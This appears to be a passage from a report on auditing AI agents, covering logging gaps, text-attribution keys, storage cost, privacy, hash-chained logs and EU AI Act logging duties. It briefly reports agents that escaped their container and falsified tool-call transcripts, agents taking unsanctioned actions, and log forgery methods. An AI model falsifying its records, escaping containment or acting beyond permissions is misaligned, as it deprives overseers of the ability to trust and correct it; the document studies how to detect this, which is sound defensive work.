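OpenAI reports that none of the attempts to manipulate tool calls that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or it may mean that the logs stored whatever output they received, in which case they would be intact but still wrong about what had run.

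Recording activity in a second place could expose this kind of falsification. In one of the agents' tests, the command in the transcript should have created a file, but no file appeared. An investigator with an independent record of the file system could have found that mismatch without reading the agent's reasoning. That record would have to be stored where the agents couldn't alter it, because they had already escaped their container.

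### Delays and gaps in other cases

Other incidents in 2026 were also discovered or disclosed long after they happened. An AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but this was discovered only in August, and notification followed on 10 September, 84 days after the access. At least ten of those days passed after the discovery, so better detection could not have removed the whole delay. Anthropic disclosed in July that breaches involving its models dated back to April. These dates alone don't show whether the relevant actions were missing from the logs or were recorded but not read.

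A partial review can easily miss such actions. In 122 test runs, the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. A reviewer who read 12 randomly chosen runs would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of these actions. A log that only flagged each run as acceptable or not would have shown 10 problem runs, but not that some contained more than one unsanctioned action.

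A commercial product can also fail to create the log entry at all. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, could summarise a file without leaving the expected audit entry when its answer didn't include a link to the file. Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it, but Korman criticised the company for deciding not to tell customers.

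A customer investigating a leak that happened before the fix could therefore search the Copilot log, find no access to the leaked file, and wrongly rule Copilot out. The fix can't add the missing entries to old logs, and a customer who doesn't know about the fault would see nothing in the log to suggest that an entry is missing. OpenAI's June alert was a different kind of failure, since the evidence was available to anyone who reviewed it later.

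### Rebuilding links between recorded steps

Some tools try to work out after a run how its recorded steps were connected. AgentTrace, described by Wang and colleagues, builds a graph of causes and traces an error back through it. Another tool, AGDebugger, restarts a group of agents from a saved point with an altered message so a developer can see how the run changes.

Wang and colleagues note that links an agent's software recorded at the time stay closer to the evidence, while links inferred later can reveal connections the software didn't record. An inferred graph can suggest that a shell command led to a file write, but only if the log contains both. Rerunning the agent can't reliably recover a missing event, because the agent may act differently the second time.

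### Identifying the author of a text

Sometimes the only record left is the text the agents produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a way to recover which of several agents wrote each part of that text. The method gives each agent a secret key before the run. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a range of likely candidates, and the key slightly changes the odds of these choices. An auditor who holds a register of the keys can later test which agent's pattern appears in each passage.

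A simplified example shows why this needs a reasonable amount of text. Suppose a key favours half of all possible tokens. In *n* tokens of unmarked text, about *n*/2 would come from the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If *k* tokens come from that half, the strength of the evidence is

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2)/(√*n*/2)

A 200-token email with 130 favoured tokens has a *z* of about 4.2, which would be very unlikely by chance. A 20-token message with the same proportion, 13 favoured tokens, has a *z* of only about 1.3, which happens by chance fairly often. The auditor also has to test several keys and find where one agent's passage ends and the next begins, and both make errors more likely.

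The paper reports that the method attributes passages accurately and preserves text quality, including when someone has removed the agents' names, shuffled the boundaries between their turns or blanked out private details. However, *Auditable Agents* reports that with all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed text to the right agent in only 21.51% to 24.45% of cases across three test set-ups, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the alternatives.

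That is clearly better than the alternatives, but more than three-quarters of the attributions would still be wrong or missing. An investigator could use such a result to decide which agent to examine first, but it would be poor grounds for blaming that agent.

Even perfect attribution would identify only the author of a surviving text. *Auditable Agents* points out that the method doesn't reconstruct which agents communicated with each other. The method also can't work on text that agents wrote before they had keys, so it could not have helped with the messages from July.

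In the invented run, the email to customer A would carry the agent's mark, so an auditor could confirm which agent wrote it. The email would not show that the agent had read B's record, because nothing from that record went into the summary. The refused deletion produced no text for A. The script's outside contact was a network connection, and the model did not choose any words the script may have sent over it.

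## The cost, privacy and protection of detailed logs

A company could avoid many of the gaps that hampered the July investigators by recording everything its agents do. Such a log is usually affordable to store but expensive to read, and its contents can harm the people they describe.

### How much there is to store

Suppose the company in the invented example runs its agent 10,000 times a day, and every run has the same eight events. Assume also that:

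- a short status entry takes 0.2 kilobytes (kB), and an entry with all nine kinds of field takes 1 kB, with hashes in place of long texts;
- the instructions and tool descriptions take 20 kB, and each tool call and its result add 5 kB to the conversation;
- the model replies six times, five times with a tool call and once with a closing message short enough to ignore;
- the operating system reports 500 events of 0.2 kB each, about as many as AgentSight captured in its staged attack.

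| Contents of the log | Per run | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Run status | 0.2 kB | 0.7 GB |
| Tool names and status, five entries | 1 kB | 3.7 GB |
| All nine kinds of field, eight entries | 8 kB | 29 GB |
| All nine, plus the conversation stored once | 53 kB | 193 GB |
| All nine, plus every prompt as sent | 203 kB | 741 GB |
| All nine, every prompt and every operating-system event | 303 kB | 1,106 GB |

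The prompts take so much space because the runtime sends the whole conversation back to the model after each tool call. A log that keeps every prompt therefore stores the early parts again and again. If the first prompt has size *s* and each later one is larger by *g*, then *n* prompts take up

*ns* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

The six prompts in the example total 195 kB. The second term grows with the square of *n*, so the prompts from longer sessions take much more storage. With 65 tool calls, about the average in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the prompts would take about 12 MB, 35 times as much as storing the conversation once.

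The fields that identify capabilities make up less than 3% of the largest log, so storage cost is a poor reason to keep only tool names. If a gigabyte costs two cents a month, storing a full year of the largest log costs about $22 a month. Searchable storage costs more, and AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* warns that logs with no retention limit become expensive to store and hard to search.

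Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. If a person spent one minute on each run, a day's runs would take 167 hours, or a full working day for about 21 people. At AgentPex's price of two cents a trace, a model judge would cost $200 a day, enough to pay for about nine months of that storage. Recording needn't slow the agent much, since the gateway Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

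### Private information in the log

If the log keeps the results of tool calls, the entry for event 2 contains a copy of B's record. Employees who can read the log but not the customer database can then read B's data, which repeats the exposure the log was supposed to reveal. Logging command lines is also risky, because people sometimes put passwords in them.

AWS recommends removing personal information before a log entry reaches storage, because afterwards every use of the log raises a data-protection concern. It calls this "the only reliable place to do it". But an automatic filter could easily remove too much. For example, it might remove the address accounts@customer-a.example because it looks like personal information, and an auditor then couldn't tell that the email left the company. The filter could avoid this by replacing each address with a consistent code and recording whether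 the address is outside the company.

In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe Google's view that logs are an attack surface and need their own protection, since they may contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters.

An agent's log also describes the people the agent works for. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Chappidi and colleagues which found that record-keeping for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and lead to resistance. In the example, the log shows when employee 114 approved each message. An auditor could use these times to find approvals given too quickly for anyone to have read the message. A manager could also use them to rank employees by speed. Employees who expect to be ranked have a reason to avoid the logged agent and do the work some other way.

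### What a company can leave out

*Auditable Agents* responds to the objection that audits are too costly or invasive by proposing better-designed evidence, with methods including selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. It states that it hasn't established which of these methods leave a record good enough for an audit. The four policies from the example run offer a small test of this. They prohibit completing a call to the delete tool, reading other customers' records, sending outside mail without approval, and making other outside contact after reading customer data.

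Each log entry should record at least the action, the resource's identifier, the authority for the action, the decision, the result, the time, and the entry's run and parent. Without the result, if the runtime allowed a deletion but the database refused it, an auditor would think the deletion had gone through.

| Choice | Policies the company can still check | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fields for every event, no contents | all four | the text of messages and results |
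| Contents in a separate store for 30 days | all four | the text, after 30 days |
| Hashes in place of contents | all four | the text, unless another copy survives |
| Contents for high-risk actions only | all four | the results of routine reads |
| Minimum fields, but for only one read in ten | deletion and mail reliably, the other two rarely | most evidence about which records the agent read |
| Full logs for one run in 100 | all four in that run, none in the other 99 | most rare uses of a capability |

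Storing contents separately from the rest of the log lets the company delete them early and show them to fewer people. AWS, a vendor, suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. The right period depends on how long problems take to surface. The access to the Australian Medicare portal went undiscovered for at least 44 days, so contents kept for 30 days would have been deleted before anyone discovered it. In the invented run, the company could still prove after 30 days that the agent had read B's record, but it might not be able to show whether B's data had got into the summary for A.

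Hashing may not hide a short value, because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A company with 50,000 customers could hash every customer number and find the one that matches a log entry almost at once. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this for anyone without the secret. The company can still check the policy on reads when record numbers are hashed, because the hash of B's number won't match the hash of A's. Hashing a recipient's address makes the log less useful, because the hash doesn't show whether the address is outside the company.

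If the company treats reads as low-risk and keeps a random one in ten of their log entries, it has only a 10% chance of keeping the entry for B. Reads also matter for the policy on outside contact, which applies only after the agent has read customer data. The agent read two records before it ran the script, so the chance that the log contains at least one of those reads is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

**Saving more detail for high-risk actions** keeps contents where they matter most, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky. If the task is about customer A, reading customer B's record is a problem, even though it uses the same capability as reading A's. A rule based on the task works better here. The runtime could compare each record number with the customer named in the task and save more detail when they differ.

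**Sampling whole runs.** If the agent uses a capability in *k* runs and the company keeps a random share *r* of all runs, the chance that it keeps none of the *k* is about

(1 − *r*)ᵏ

Suppose the agent deletes a customer record in three of one day's 10,000 runs, and the company keeps the logs of a random 1% of runs. The chance that it keeps none of the three logs showing a deletion is 0.99³, or 97%. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, it would have to keep the logs of about 63% of runs. Sampling also weakens any conclusion that a capability is unused. If the sampled 1% contains no deletion, the 95% upper limit on the deletion rate is about 3% of runs, the same as if the company had run the agent only 100 times.

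Keeping full records for only a sample of runs can be enough for questions about common behaviour, such as how often the agent misquotes a price. For rare actions, it is better to hold every full record until the run ends, then discard the contents unless the run included a refusal, an approval or the use of an unusual capability. The company keeps the minimum fields for every run either way. If the log misses an action, such as a script connecting to an outside system when nothing monitors the network, that action can't cause the full record to be kept.

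### Protecting the record from changes

*Auditable Agents* ranks protection on a scale with four levels.

| Level | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | nothing | anyone who can write to the log can change it unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | nobody can delete or reorder entries | no hash ties an entry to its original text |
| 2, hash-chained | a changed entry no longer fits the entries after it | someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
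| 3, signed | outsiders can check the log without trusting the system that wrote it | whoever has the signing key can sign a false log |

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash. Let *H* be the hash function and *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ the texts of three entries from the invented run. The short hashes are made up.

| Entry | Text | How to compute the hash | Stored hash |
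|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read record of customer B, done | *h*₁ = *H*(*E*₁) | 4a7e |
| 2 | delete customer record, refused | *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *E*₂) | b1d0 |
| 3 | run `usage.sh`, done | *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *E*₃) | 92fc |

Suppose someone changes "customer B" to "customer A" in the first entry. An auditor who recomputes its hash gets 07c3, which doesn't match the stored 4a7e. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, the second entry no longer matches, because its hash was computed from 4a7e. The forger therefore has to recompute all three hashes.

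Anyone who controls the log can do that, since hash functions are public. The forged chain is consistent, but it ends in a different hash, such as 5e18. An auditor can detect the forgery only by comparing that hash with a copy of 92fc kept somewhere the forger couldn't reach. With that copy, the auditor can also tell if the forger has deleted the third entry, even though the first two still form a valid chain.

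A digital signature on the last hash covers all three entries, because that hash depends on all of them. A forger without the private key can't sign 5e18. But if the runtime holds the key, anyone who takes over the runtime can sign anything, so a separate system should do the signing.

Even a signed chain can't prove that every event has an entry. If the runtime never recorded the read of B's record, the other two entries would still form a valid chain. A signed chain also can't prove that an entry was true when the runtime wrote it. Signing the falsified transcripts from the July incident would have preserved their false entries and made them look more trustworthy.

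*Auditable Agents* found that only two of the approaches it surveyed had any protection of this kind. Aegis, which some of the same researchers built, reaches the top level with signed, hash-chained records.

Protecting logs against changes can conflict with privacy. AWS recommends immutable storage for compliance logs, but a company that stores B's data this way may be unable to delete it on request. Deleting a text from a hash chain also makes the chain fail its check. The solution is to store each text outside the chain and put only a keyed hash of it in the chain, with a different key for each text. The company can then delete a text and its key without breaking the chain.

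### Who should see what

Shi and DiFranzo argue that one trace rarely serves everyone, because a full trace may expose sensitive data and a summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend a different view for each role, all linked to the same action identifier and source record. The views for the invented run might look like this.

| Person | What they need | What to withhold |
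|---|---|---|
| Employee 207, the user | the mail sent, the other record read, the refused deletion, and what they can still undo | the contents of B's record |
| Developer | tool calls, errors and the state of the system | customers' details, where test data will do |
| Auditor | permissions, policy versions, decisions, approvals and the original entries | contents, unless a finding depends on them |
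| Customer B | that an agent read B's record, on whose authority, and how to complain | A's data and the rest of the run |

An auditor's access should leave a record too, since someone who can search every run can also look up a particular employee or customer.

A company is most likely to forget B's view. In 63 public papers and documents about agents, Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of monitoring traces in 37, of recovery after a wrong action in two, and of a way to challenge an action in one. They chose technically detailed documents and could assess only what was public, so companies may have complaint procedures that the documents don't mention. But B can't use such a procedure to complain about event 2 without knowing that it happened.

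### What practitioners asked for

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. The questions about permissions went to 107 of them, who could choose several improvements:

- 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs;
- 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources;
- 47.7% wanted more transparency about the agent's activity;
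- 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed.

One interviewee wanted every command logged to provide an audit trail. Another imagined a map of the file system showing where the agent had been and what it had seen. A third had refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue another way and could not tell whether it was respecting those refusals. A log of the refused requests, the agent's later actions and the resources they involved would help to determine this.

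Many of the same people struggle to keep up with the information they already have. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources easier to find. The minimum fields suit this better than a log of everything, since a program can sort and filter them by resource or decision.

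The respondents were volunteers who chose from a fixed list, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. They were also agent users, and customers whose records end up in the logs might make different requests.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirements on this subject, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore probably high-risk, unlike one that mails customers a summary of their usage.

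The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. It must also be able to record events relevant to monitoring by the provider, the organisation that develops the system, after sale, and by the deployer, the organisation that uses it, during operation.

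The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, the level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article doesn't mention tool calls, permissions or approvals.

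Article 12 therefore doesn't explicitly require a capability-level log, but a regulator could still decide that some agents need one. If an agent ranks applicants and can also send rejections, a log that doesn't show which rejections it sent would be little help in identifying a risk. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This interpretation has no legal force.

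Two other articles set how long organisations must keep the logs. Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a deployer wouldn't have to keep a record that exists only on an outside supplier's servers.

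None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows the new dates above the article. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes made by the amending law, and none of them alters the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

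### What the standards leave open

Those standards are supposed to explain how to comply with Article 12. Two of them concern logging, and neither was final in June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027 for the European standard, about six months before the first duties apply.

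*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical organisation VDE, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft called for details of errors, retries, fallbacks and escalations, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers, but imposed no fixed format. The summary doesn't mention the permissions in force or the resource an action affected, although a provider could log both.

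The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on identifying the events to log and continually reassessing that choice, and on retention, protection and privacy. It is written for AI systems in every sector, so the provider will probably still have to decide which of an agent's capabilities need an entry.

### The pull of data-protection law

The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 applies unless other law, in particular the law on personal data, provides otherwise. EU data-protection law, mainly the GDPR, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that comprehensive audit records can conflict with this principle but does not work out how to reconcile them.

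datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. For a high-risk system, AWS's 30 to 90 days for operational logs would therefore be too short for any log that the articles cover. The 30-day store for contents raises a harder question. If the contents count as part of the automatically generated log, deleting them after 30 days could breach the minimum unless data-protection law requires the deletion. If the system never logs them, there is nothing to keep. A company has to settle this when it designs the log, and the safest design is probably one that can meet Article 12's purposes with the minimum fields and as few contents as possible.

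### Guidance without legal force

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is much more specific about agents, but it describes itself as "not a policy document" and is not binding. In the companion report, Bengio and colleagues advise agent developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Developers should also let users inspect what the agent did for them. The organisation that deploys the agent should adapt the logging to its use, protect the log against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

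This advice would produce a log with far more detail than Article 12 explicitly requires, and with more private information. Its list of things to log omits the permissions in force, but a separate principle on identity says organisations should be able to establish on whose behalf an agent acted and with what authorisation. A company would have to combine the list with that principle to get a capability-level log.

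Bengio and colleagues also write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 directly supports automatic recording, but it doesn't mention tampering, and how much of a run must be reconstructable from the log depends on the system's intended purpose.
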